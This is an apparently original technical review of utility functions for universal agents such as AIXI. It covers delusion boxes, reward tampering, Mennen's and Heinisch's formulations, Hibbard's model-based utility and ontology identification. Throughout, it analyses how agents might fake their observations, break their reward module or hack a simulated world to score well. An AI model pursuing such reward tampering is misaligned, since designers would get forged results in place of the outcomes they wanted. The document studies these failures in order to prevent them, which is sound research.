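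This solves the problem of the memory cell. Suppose *U* counts the games that the agent has won, judging by the moves in its history. Writing a 1 into the cell adds no moves and no wins, so the agent has no reason to do it. This depends on the agent applying *U* itself to the futures it imagines. If a module in the agent calculated *U* and passed the result on as a reward, and the agent chose its actions by predicting the module's future output, it would also predict that a broken module could output 1 forever, and would want to break it.

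The agent can still manipulate its observations. An agent that judges games by its camera could hold a photograph of a won position up to the lens. Cohen argues that whenever a program calculates reward from observations, the agent has an incentive to interfere with the program's input. He adds that an observation may reveal very little about the world. Most of an agent's camera images might be pitch black, even though the situations that produced them differ enormously in value.

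Dewey's function can use more than the latest image, because the history also contains the agent's actions. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each action includes the program for the delusion box. A designer could therefore assign zero utility to any history in which the agent used any program other than the one that passes observations on unchanged. A goal-seeker would then gain nothing from the box, which it used only because its goal ignored actions.

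But this rule covers only the box the designer knew about. The agent could build another one, pay someone to stand in front of the camera with a photograph, or find a trick nobody has thought of. These would also leave traces in the history, as motor commands and messages, but the designer would have to recognise them. That is difficult because the same commands can do different things in different worlds. A sequence of arm movements that opens a curtain in one room might hang up a photograph in another. If both produce the same image, the two histories are identical and *U* must give them the same score.

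A designer cannot feasibly list the acceptable histories, because an agent with two possible actions and two possible percepts has 4^30, or about a billion billion, possible histories after thirty steps. The designer needs a general rule instead. Cohen points out that nobody could write one without knowing which situation each possible history reflects and how valuable that situation would be.

Dewey's own response to this difficulty is an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. It assigns each candidate function a probability given the history, and maximises the probability-weighted average of the candidates' scores. The designer no longer has to choose a single function but must specify how the history counts as evidence for one candidate over another. If the agent can manipulate that evidence, it may be able to steer itself towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

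### Which utility functions AIXI can have

In the formula above, the agent's life ends at step *m*. If the agent can live forever, some utility functions leave it without a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a button that gives a reward only the first time the agent presses it. The reward at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

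Wyeth and Hutter rule out cases like the button by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. The button violates this condition because an agent that has waited for a million steps might still get almost 1 or might get 0. A sum of rewards satisfies it if the weights of later rewards shrink quickly enough. With weights of 2^−*t* and rewards between 0 and 1, two histories that agree for the first twenty steps can differ in utility by at most about one millionth. Wyeth and Hutter show that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy.

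This restricts what an agent can want, even among things it can see. Suppose a designer wants it to see a living tree at some point, no matter when, and gives a utility of 1 to every history that contains such an observation and 0 to all others. This function isn't continuous, since after any number of treeless steps the tree might still appear. The designer can fix this by making later sightings worth less. (The discontinuous version may still have an optimal policy in some worlds, but Wyeth and Hutter's result doesn't guarantee one.)

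Wyeth and Hutter's other condition is that the utility function is lower semicomputable, which means that an algorithm can produce rising estimates that approach its true value, although there may be no way to tell how close they are. They show that if a non-negative utility function is both continuous and lower semicomputable, then the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable too, provided the agent takes a pessimistic view of hypotheses that stop making predictions. This doesn't make the agent computable, because an action whose value is currently estimated at 0.6 may still overtake one estimated at 0.7.

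If the agent treats the end of a hypothesis's predictions as its own death, the utility function has to assign values to finite histories as well as infinite ones. If the agent treats the end as ignorance about what happens next, it considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and picks the policy with the best worst case. To do this, it replaces the ordinary expected value with a Choquet integral, a kind of average that still works when probabilities don't add up to one.

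The choice can reverse a decision. In Wyeth and Hutter's world with a safe and a risky action, playing safe was the better policy, at 1 against 2/3, on the view that the end means death. Now treat the end as ignorance. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The value *V* of always taking the risk is then the average of two equally likely cases. In one, the agent gets the reward of 2, which has a weight of 1/2 at the first step, and faces the same situation again at half the weight. In the other, it gets the worst continuation:

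$$V = \tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac{V}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\cdot 1, \quad\text{so}\quad V=\tfrac43.$$

The pessimistic agent takes the risk because the worst outcome it considers possible is better than death. If 0 is also a possible reward and none are negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward and the two views agree, which lets Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case. They don't claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs and doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down.

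Whichever view the agent takes, its utility function can't depend on what happens to the tree after its predictions end. The finite history gets the same value whether the tree stands for another century or falls the next day. Wyeth and Hutter greatly extend the range of possible utility functions, but the input is always a history, so a complete simulation that produces the same history as a real tree gets the same score.

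Such a function can still take the difference into account on average. For an agent with a life of fixed length, let *V*(*q*, *h*) be the value of a history *h* in the world program *q*, for instance 1 if *q* contains a real tree and 0 if it only simulates one. Then define

$$U(h) = \sum_q w_q(h)\,V(q,h),$$

where *w*_q(*h*) is the probability that the agent gives to *q* after the history *h*. The input of *U* is only the history, but an agent that maximises *U* makes the same choices as one that maximises *V*, because averaging over the worlds that fit each history doesn't change the overall expected value. It would avoid even forgeries that its designer had never thought of, as long as its hypotheses included them. But to write down this *U*, the designer first needs *V*, which has to specify what counts as a real tree inside a program.

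## Utility functions that look at the world program

A designer who can specify what counts as a real tree inside a program can use that judgement directly, without translating it into scores for histories. In 2012, Alex Mennen did this by giving AIXI's action rule a utility function that takes the world program as an input. He credits Nick Hay with a similar formulation from 2005. In *Optimal Agents*, Hay treats wanting something as wanting a variable in the environment to have a particular value. For an air conditioner, the variable is the room's temperature over time. In the most general case, it is the state of the universe for the next *T* years.

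### Moving the reward inside the sum

For each imagined future, AIXI multiplies the sum of the rewards by the probability of the percepts:

$$[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\;\xi(e_1\ldots e_m\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_m)$$

The maxima over actions and the sums over percepts stand to the left of this expression and don't change in what follows. The expression doesn't mention any particular world, so Mennen first writes ξ out as a sum over programs:

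$$[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *q*(*a*_1…*a*_m) is the output of the program *q* when it receives those actions. All programs in this sum output the same percepts and therefore the same rewards, so the bracket can move inside:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The total is still the same, but each program now has its own term, and the bracket no longer has to be equal for all of them. Mennen replaces it with a utility function *U* whose inputs are the program and the actions:

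$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* doesn't take the percepts as input because running *q* on the actions reproduces them, along with everything else that happens in the program, such as changes on its work tape.

Suppose two programs, of 10 and 11 bits, fit the agent's history, and both show it a picture of a diamond if it presses a button. In the 10-bit program the picture comes from a real diamond, and in the 11-bit program it comes from a screen. If the picture carries a reward of 1, AIXI scores pressing the button at 1/1024 + 1/2048, or 3/2048. If *U* is 1 for a real diamond and 0 for a screen, only the first program contributes, and the score is 2/2048.

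The agent doesn't need to know which program is true, because it calculates *U* for every program that fits its history when it plans. But the maxima over actions are to the left of the sum over programs, so the agent has to choose one action for all the programs that would have sent it the same percepts. The rule also doesn't specify how *U* would identify a stone in a program's memory, and it assumes that the true world is among the programs.

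Mennen assumes that *U* is bounded, because the sum might not converge otherwise. A program 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight but could contain a billion times as many diamonds. For a related set-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* proves that an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined, given some assumptions, one of which may not be plausible. If the agent has a finite life and finitely many possible percepts, a history-based function avoids this problem because it has only finitely many histories to score. Those limits don't help a world-based function, because infinitely many programs fit even a single history.

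### Agents that live forever

Hutter's AIXI can handle an endless life by planning, at each step *k*, only as far as some distant step *m*_k. This doesn't suit Mennen's function, because what happens in a program can depend on all the agent's actions, including those after *m*_k. He therefore has the agent compare complete policies:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\;\sup_{p}\;\sum_{q}U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_k\,a^{pq}_{k+1}a^{pq}_{k+2}\ldots)\;2^{-\ell(q)}$$

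Here *p* ranges over the policies that fit the past and take action *a*_k now, *q* ranges over the programs that fit the past, and the superscript *pq* marks the actions that *p* takes in *q*. The supremum, written "sup", is the lowest number that no policy's score exceeds. Mennen uses it instead of a maximum because there may be no best policy among infinitely many.

He shows how this rule can fail with an example like Wyeth and Hutter's button, where first pressing in step *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* and waiting forever is worth 0. The supremum for waiting is always 1, because a policy can get arbitrarily close to 1 by waiting long enough before pressing. Pressing now is worth less than 1, so the agent waits at every step and ends up with 0, the lowest utility available.

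Mennen excludes such cases with a continuity condition. A series of action sequences converges to a limit if, for every step, all but finitely many of them take the same action in that step as the limit does. His condition is that the utilities must then converge as well:

$$\text{if } a^{(n)}\to a, \text{ then } U(q,a^{(n)})\to U(q,a), \text{ for every program } q.$$

The button breaks this condition, because sequences that press later and later converge to waiting forever, while their utilities approach 1 and not 0.

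Mennen proves that, under this condition, some policy reaches the supremum and the agent's rule follows it. In the first of the proof's two parts, he constructs a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum and which converge to the agent's own policy. He goes through all finite sequences of percepts one by one and fixes the agent's response to each. Once the first response is fixed, a policy can still come within 1/2 of the supremum, after the second within 1/4, and so on.

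Mennen then shows that the values of converging policies also converge. For each program, the utility eventually settles close to its limit, although this may take ten steps for one program and a million for another. After enough steps, the programs whose utilities have settled hold nearly all the weight. The rest have little effect on the value because their total weight is small and *U* is bounded.

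A utility function can meet both requirements and still depend entirely on things the agent never perceives. For example, let *D*_t be 1 if the vault in program *q* contains a real diamond in step *t*, and 0 otherwise, and define

$$U(q,a)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}D_t(q,\,a_1\ldots a_t).$$

This function lies between 0 and 1, and no percept appears in it. It is continuous for the same reason that a sum of rewards with these weights is.

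If a designer insists on a function that isn't continuous, Mennen suggests that the agent choose a small number ε at the start, pick any policy within ε of the supremum, and follow it forever. In the button example with ε = 0.001, it could commit to pressing in step 2,000, which is worth 0.9995.

### The same choices from a function of histories

Mennen wrote his proposal in response to Anja Heinisch, who had replaced AIXI's rewards with a history-based utility function. Heinisch then compared the two approaches by allowing a different utility function *U*_ν for each environment ν. She proved that these environment-specific functions have the same expressive power as a single function of the history, meaning that for every function of either kind, one of the other kind leads an agent with the same prior to the same choices.

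One direction is trivial. Given a history-based function *U*, let *U*_ν(*h*) = *U*(*h*) for every environment ν.

For the other direction, write ν(*h*) for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in the history *h*, given its actions, and define ξ(*h*) in the same way. Then set

$$U(h)=\frac{1}{\xi(h)}\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,U_\nu(h).$$

An agent that maximises a history-based function weighs each possible complete history by ξ(*h*) × *U*(*h*). Multiplying the equation by ξ(*h*) gives

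$$\xi(h)\,U(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h)\,U_\nu(h),$$

and the right-hand side is exactly what the same history contributes for an agent with environment-specific utilities. The two agents agree on the contribution of every history, so they give every policy the same value and make the same choices.

By Bayes' rule, the factor *w*_ν ν(*h*)/ξ(*h*) is the probability of ν after the history *h*, so the history-based function is the posterior expectation of the world-based one. Heinisch first suggested adding up the utilities without weights, and Mennen pointed out the mistake. Without weights, infinitely many long, improbable programs would each count as much as a short one.

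For the vault with the scale, such a function could assign 1 to a real stone and 0 to a screen or a computed vault. After one reading of a diamond's weight, the probability of a real stone was 74%, so that history scores 0.74. A history with two such readings scores 0.80, even though the contents of the vault haven't changed.

This doesn't give the agent a reason to keep weighing. After the first reading, there is a 91% chance that a second one will also show a diamond's weight and raise the score to 0.80, and a 9% chance that the scale will read empty and lower the score to 0.16. On average, the score stays at 0.74.

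The formula also mixes values with beliefs. The weights *w*_ν are part of *U*(*h*), so a designer who changes the prior has to calculate a new history-based function, even if they want the same things from the world. Mennen's function doesn't need to change, because the action rule supplies the weights separately.

### What the division costs

Heinisch found a second reason to prefer the environment-specific form. Translating a history-based function into this form preserves lower semicomputability, meaning that the function's value can still be approached by increasing estimates. Translating in the other direction can lose this property, because the formula divides by ξ(*h*).

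Algorithms can approximate ξ(*h*) only from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the method for the version without actions, which runs all programs in parallel and adds a program's weight to the total whenever it finishes producing the required output. Because the total never decreases, a fraction with this total as its divisor falls as the total rises, if the numerator stays fixed.

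Suppose the programs an algorithm has found to fit so far have a total weight of 0.03, and programs with a real stone account for 0.02 of it. Its estimate of *U*(*h*) is 0.67. Then a slow program without a stone finishes and adds 0.01 to the total, and the estimate drops to 0.50. Later a program with a stone adds 0.04, and the estimate rises to 0.75. The algorithm can't determine whether another slow program will finish and change the estimate again.

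Leike and Hutter prove that this kind of loss occurs. Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable, but the conditional probabilities obtained from it by division are only limit-computable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this means an estimate may get worse at some steps. Averaging utility functions does not always cause this loss, because if all environments have the same computable utility function, the average is that function.

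An agent that uses Mennen's rule never has to do the division. It adds up *U* × 2^−ℓ(*q*) over the fitting programs, and if *U* is lower semicomputable and never negative, this sum can only rise as more programs finish. This qualifies Wyeth and Hutter's claim that their history-based framework subsumes Mennen's proposal, among others. Heinisch's lemma supports the claim for the choices of an agent with a finite life. But Wyeth and Hutter's computability theorem requires a lower semicomputable utility function, and the averaged version of Mennen's may not be one.

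### Declining the delusion box

Heinisch uses her framework to argue that a universal agent with a well-specified utility function doesn't choose to build a delusion box. To simplify the problem, she assumes that a single action *a*\*, available only in the last step, builds the box in some environments but not in others. She also assumes that the designers have identified the set *B* of all environments in which *a*\* builds the box, and have set the utility of taking *a*\* there to zero.

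The agent then chooses *a*\* only if, for every other action *a*,

$$\sum_{\nu\notin B}w_\nu(h)\,\bar U_\nu(a^*)\;\ge\;\sum_{\nu}w_\nu(h)\,\bar U_\nu(a),$$

where *w*_ν(*h*) is the current probability of ν and *Ū*_ν(*a*) is the expected utility of taking *a* in ν. Environments from *B* are missing on the left, so the box can't contribute anything in favour of *a*\*. (Zero has to be the lowest possible utility. If honest work could score below zero, the box might be an attractive way out.)

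Suppose a lever replaces the camera feed with a recording in 70% of the worlds, by weight, and starts a diamond-making machine in the other 30%. The machine is worth 0.8 and the recording is worth 0, so pulling the lever is worth 0.24. Polishing an existing diamond is worth 0.5 in every world, so the agent leaves the lever alone. With the percentages reversed, pulling the lever is worth 0.56, so the agent pulls it and has a 30% chance of ending up with a recording. The lemma therefore removes the incentive to build a box but doesn't prevent accidents.

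The more serious weakness is the assumption that the designers have identified every environment in *B*. There are infinitely many environments, so they would need a general test rather than a list. The test would also have to be correct for every action. If a world allows a thousand kinds of delusion box and the test recognises 999 of them, the agent can still get the full score from the last one, and it would be likely to find it because it searches for the best action.

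Heinisch conceded this in her discussion with Mennen. Even if utilities refer to environments, somebody still has to specify which combinations of actions and environments contain a delusion box, and she called this the same problem in a different form. She gave the example of a utility function that rewards the actions for rescuing a damsel in distress. The designers picture a heroic rescue, but the agent is much more likely to save a princess in a video game.

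Mennen thought that AIXI could handle this easily because, if one program imitates another's communication with the agent while doing something else in the background, AIXI considers both. The hypotheses can therefore represent the difference, but *U* still has to score them correctly.

Mennen's version has an advantage here, though, if *U* depends on the state of the world rather than on observations, with exceptions for known boxes. A function that counts stones in the vault doesn't need a test for boxes, because replacing the camera feed doesn't add a stone, even if it's done with a kind of box nobody has thought of. The designers need a test for stones instead. If that test counts an image file in the program's memory as a stone, the agent will produce image files.

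### What an environment leaves out

Heinisch stated her lemmas for environments, which specify only the probabilities of percepts. Mennen objected that this defeated part of his purpose, which was to avoid privileging observations over events the agent can't observe. An environment and a history may not determine those events.

Heinisch thought that the two forms were practically equivalent and asked for a counterexample. Mennen described an agent that cares whether the head of a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, prints zeros on a part of the tape that the agent can't read. A program determines whether this happens, because it determines the machine's entire state at each step, but the probabilities of percepts don't determine it. Heinisch is right about prediction, but Mennen's agent needs to know what is on the part of the tape it can't read.

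His objection limits what an environment-specific function can express, but the proof of equal expressive power still holds and also applies to programs. For programs, the proof gives the same kind of average as in the example of the real and the simulated tree. An agent that scores each history by averaging over the tape's possible contents makes the same choices as one that cares directly about the zeros on the tape.

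### Averaging over equivalent programs

Neither Mennen nor Heinisch applied this method to interaction-equivalent programs, which send the agent the same percepts as each other whatever it does. The following derivation is original to this report and uses only their formulas.

Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be two such programs, with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. In Mennen's rule, the innermost sum includes a program if it outputs the right percepts, so it always includes both or neither. When it includes them, their joint contribution is

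$$2^{-\ell_1}U(q_1,a)+2^{-\ell_2}U(q_2,a)=\left(2^{-\ell_1}+2^{-\ell_2}\right)\bar U(a),$$

where

$$\bar U(a)=\frac{2^{-\ell_1}U(q_1,a)+2^{-\ell_2}U(q_2,a)}{2^{-\ell_1}+2^{-\ell_2}}.$$

The two utilities don't appear anywhere else in the rule, so the agent would make all the same choices if both were replaced with the average *Ū*. The weights in this average come from the prior, and no experience changes them, because the posterior odds of interaction-equivalent hypotheses are fixed.

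Suppose the program with a real vault is 100 bits long and the program with a simulated vault is 103. Their weights are then 8 to 1. A diamond is worth 1 in the real vault and 0 in the simulated one, so making a diamond has an expected value of 8/9, or about 0.889. If the agent can instead do something worth 0.9 in both worlds, it does that. If the program with the simulated vault is 104 bits long, the weights are 16 to 1, the expected value rises to 16/17, or about 0.941, and the agent makes the diamond.

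| Length of the real-vault program | Length of the simulated-vault program | Weights | Value of making a diamond | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 97 bits | 1 to 8 | 0.111 | The sure 0.9 |
| 100 bits | 100 bits | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | The sure 0.9 |
| 100 bits | 103 bits | 8 to 1 | 0.889 | The sure 0.9 |
| 100 bits | 104 bits | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | The diamond |
| 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 | 0.999 | The diamond |

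The agent prefers the diamond to a sure utility of *s* when the simulated-vault program is more than log₂(*s*/(1 − *s*)) bits longer. For *s* = 0.9, the threshold is about 3.2 bits.

If the prior favors the real world over the simulated one by 8 to 1, an agent that values a real diamond at 1 and a simulated one at 0 behaves, in these two worlds, exactly like an agent that values either kind at 0.889. An observer therefore couldn't infer the first agent's preference for real diamonds from anything it does there. The two agents would behave differently only if somebody changed the prior. At 16 to 1, the first agent would value making a diamond at 0.941 and the second still at 0.889.

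A stronger preference for the real thing can lead to fewer real diamonds. Suppose a real diamond is worth 1 and a simulated one is worth −10. At odds of 8 to 1 that the vault is real, making a diamond is worth (8 − 10)/9, or about −0.22, so the agent prefers an empty vault, which is worth 0. If the vault is real, the designer then misses out on a real diamond. At 16 to 1, making a diamond is worth about 0.35, so the agent makes it.

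This arithmetic assumes one program for each world, but a universal agent's hypotheses include many programs for the same world, and the agent averages over all of them. If eight different 103-bit programs simulated the vault, their joint weight would equal that of the single 100-bit program, and making a diamond would be worth only 0.5. So the agent's choice also depends on how many programs simulate the vault, and *U* has to score all of them correctly.

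### One bit of difference between universal computers

Program lengths depend on the universal computer. If two designers wrote the same *U* but chose different computers, and the simulated vault took 103 bits on one and 104 on the other, their agents would permanently disagree about whether to make the diamond.

A difference of one bit hardly matters for prediction. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that changing the universal computer adds only a limited number of errors when Solomonoff's prior predicts a computable sequence of bits. They show that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI's choices.

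In one construction, they make AIXI indifferent between all policies by designing a universal computer on which every program starts with a string of *m* bits that scrambles the agent's first *m* actions. The prior gives all these strings the same weight, so on average the agent's actions have no effect on its percepts. If the agent's life ends at step *m*, every policy is then optimal. They concede that this computer is unnatural, since even its shortest program has more than *m* bits.

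A simpler trick can reverse the agent's opinion about the vault. From any universal computer, we can build a second one that reads the first bit of its program. It runs the simulated vault if that bit is 1, and otherwise passes the rest of the program to the original computer. The second computer can still run every program the original can, but the simulated vault takes 1 bit while the real one takes 101. The odds are at least 2^100 to 1 in favour of the simulation, so making a diamond is worth practically nothing to the agent.

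Most people would reject this computer as rigged, but it is hard to find a standard for choosing a better one. Leike and Hutter report that attempts to single out a natural universal computer have failed so far and that no answer is in sight. A large gap in program length offers some protection against a change of computer. If the program for the simulated vault is 40 bits longer than the program for the real one, a new computer would have to shrink that gap by more than 36 bits to make the agent prefer the sure 0.9.

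Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior protects an unjustified belief in a similar way. It gives a high weight to a world where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, this world predicts the same percepts as the ordinary mixture ξ, so its weight never falls. AIXI could test the belief by departing from the policy once, but it expects to lose too much reward by doing so.

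According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extra exploration can alleviate AIXI's failure to learn optimal behaviour. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. This can help against the dogmatic prior, since an agent that sometimes disobeys will discover whether the punishment follows. It can't help with the vault, because every experiment has the same result in both worlds. At odds of 8 to 1 between the two vault programs, the agent would make a diamond on eight draws out of nine on average and take the sure 0.9 on the rest, however long it ran.

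## Finding the object inside a learned world model

Mennen's rule lets a designer score world programs directly, but the designer still needs a scoring function. In the vault examples, that function returned 1 for a program with a real stone and 0 for any other, but actual programs don't come with labels saying which contain a real stone. One program may keep a list of atoms and their positions. Another may store the strengths of several fields at every point of a grid, and a third may store the same numbers in compressed form, so that no single part of its memory corresponds to the vault. All three can predict what the agent's camera will show equally well. They only have to share the formats of the actions they receive and the percepts they output.

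Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an extreme case in which a program might predict the agent's percepts by simulating a large universe where an advanced civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a motive to work out what the agent will see next. To extract the amount of diamond near the agent from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and decode its members' thoughts. Even that would work only if they had a concept of diamond and had kept track of how much there was.

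### Learn a model, then score it

People seem to base their motives on models they have learned. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. If he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the kitchen. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that artificial agents work the same way, in two stages. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from the model's internal states.

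After a history *h*, the agent picks the most probable program,

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where ρ(*q*) is the program's prior weight and *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that it produces the observations in *h*. Call the winner *q*₀. Its internal states may involve chance, so many sequences *z* of them can fit the same history, and the agent averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

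A universal agent would also average over programs. Hibbard's agent instead acts as if the vault were certainly real when the odds are 4 to 1 that it is real rather than simulated.

The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard therefore has the designer write a description, which software later matches to something in the model. Until step *M*, the agent follows a training utility function that makes it explore, and then it switches to the intended one.

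His main example is a world with three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. Switch *s* turns on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on at the previous step and turns off otherwise, but with 1% probability it does the opposite. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*, and it has a delusion box that covers both observations. It can also set a variable *a* that has no effect on the world. It gets a utility of 1 whenever *a* equals "the environment variable that it doesn't observe", and 0 otherwise.

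To apply this description, the agent has to discover that *r* exists. Its two observations repeat a seven-step cycle for long stretches, but two switches have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps. If the agent turns the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues as if nothing had happened, so something other than the observations must store the position in the cycle. The shortest model that explains this has three switches and the correct rules. Hibbard checked this with a small program that tried 1,458 combinations of short rules and starting values. Only the correct rules and a version of them with two inputs swapped reproduced the cycle.

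The agent now has a good reason to leave the box off. Since *r* repeats *s* one step later, an agent that looks at *s* always knows *r* and can score 1 at every step. With the box on, it has to extrapolate, and the random flips accumulate. After 70 steps without looking, its guess of *r* is right about 72% of the time, and after 350 steps about 51%.

In a second example, the goal concerns a switch that the agent can see. The switch keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value, and the agent scores 1 if its previous action matched the switch. By watching the switch, the agent can predict three steps out of four and guess the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. With the box permanently on, it averages 0.5. The learned model separates the observation from the switch because, after the agent briefly uses the box, the observation returns to its earlier value.

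Adopting a utility function that is easier to satisfy would be another way for the agent to delude itself. Hibbard proves that it won't do this if its environment can't read or alter its program and it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The agent judges every change by its present utility function, and pursuing a different goal can't score higher on that function than pursuing the present one.

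He concedes that he has only examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. In both examples, the agent stays out of the box because its score depends on knowing something that keeps changing. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations, so nothing would keep it out of the box. Nor would anything keep out an agent that wants a stone in the vault and has already made one. It might watch illusions from then on, but the stone would still be there.

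The other limit Hibbard admits is more serious, because every description makes assumptions about the world. If the model has two unobserved variables, or none, "the variable that it doesn't observe" doesn't identify a single variable. Designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function in terms of the finished model, while designers who know nothing about it can't write one at all. The physical world lies between these extremes, and Hibbard imagines goals for it such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with text and pictures to help the agent recognise John Smith. He assumes that recognition algorithms will match these materials to structures in the model but doesn't discuss how. The matching is trivial in a model with three switches, but it takes most of the effort in a program that stores compressed fields.

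### The diamond maximiser

The matching problem is called ontology identification. An ontology is the set of basic things a model uses to describe the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, points out that people define goals in terms of things like money or flourishing humans, while the outcome to be scored consists of a Turing machine and a record of actions and observations. To set aside the vagueness of human goals, he chooses one that looks exact, which is to maximise the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. An agent with this goal is called a diamond maximiser, and it is the standard test case for ontology identification.

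Arbital distinguishes two obstacles. The designers may know what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it, or they may be wrong about what diamond ultimately consists of. They can remove the first obstacle by fixing the format of the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the hypotheses to worlds of classical atoms, in which each atom is an entry with a number for its element, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function then counts every carbon entry whose list contains exactly four carbon atoms. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic and also assumes that nothing can damage its computer and that it knows how to turn simulated light on its camera into predicted percepts.

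The second obstacle remains. Suppose the agent runs experiments whose results only quantum physics explains. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep valuing diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no hypotheses about nuclei, so its best explanation is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera.

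In that universe, the diamonds the agent can see are patterns in the computer's memory, not bonded 6s, so they score nothing. Matter outside the simulation does count, including the computer itself, so the agent might try to hack the simulation and rearrange the computer into diamond. Arbital makes the weaker claim that the resulting behaviour isn't obvious.

Adding quantum worlds to the agent's hypotheses doesn't help if its utility function can't be used to identify carbon in them. Suppose the agent gives 99.9999% probability to a quantum world, where the function returns 0 because nothing is labelled as carbon, and one in a million to the atomic computer. It can either press graphite into diamonds or attack the simulation. Both plans score 0 in the quantum world, so the choice depends entirely on the atomic computer. Because every outcome in the quantum world has the same utility, the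 agent behaves as if that world had no probability. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about "fundamental" carbon.

Today's designers would include quantum physics, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may lie beneath them. Arbital therefore describes the need for "utility rebinding", a general procedure for redefining the terms of a utility function when the model changes. According to Arbital, no candidate formula exists.

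Rebinding also involves decisions about value. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether to still value diamonds made of carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Its old utility function doesn't determine the answer, because it didn't mention neutrons. Arbital compares this to people who care about persons, learn that minds consist of parts, and then have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of those parts.

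A commenter on the Arbital page argues that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that designers are tempted to write the definition straight into a model of physics, which the commenter considers a dead end anyway. An agent that learned from experience what the word "programmer" refers to could presumably use the same method after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason to prefer learned definitions to hand-written ones, but learning from experience brings back the problem that Cohen and his co-authors found with rewards. Every picture of a diamond has several causes, and the evidence may fit more than one of them. The commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

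### Carrying a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had earlier worked out a form of rebinding for very small worlds. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*^x contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix *A* contains the probabilities of what the agent sees in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

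The method looks for a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states under that distribution. A second translation, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. With a good pair, either model can do the other's work. One can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, and this should agree with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same observations. de Blanc measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. He searches for the translations that minimise

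$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(His printed formula has an extra factor in the two terms with *A*, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows his description in words.)

In his example, the agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. The search produced this φ, with new cells across the top and old cells down the side:

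| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

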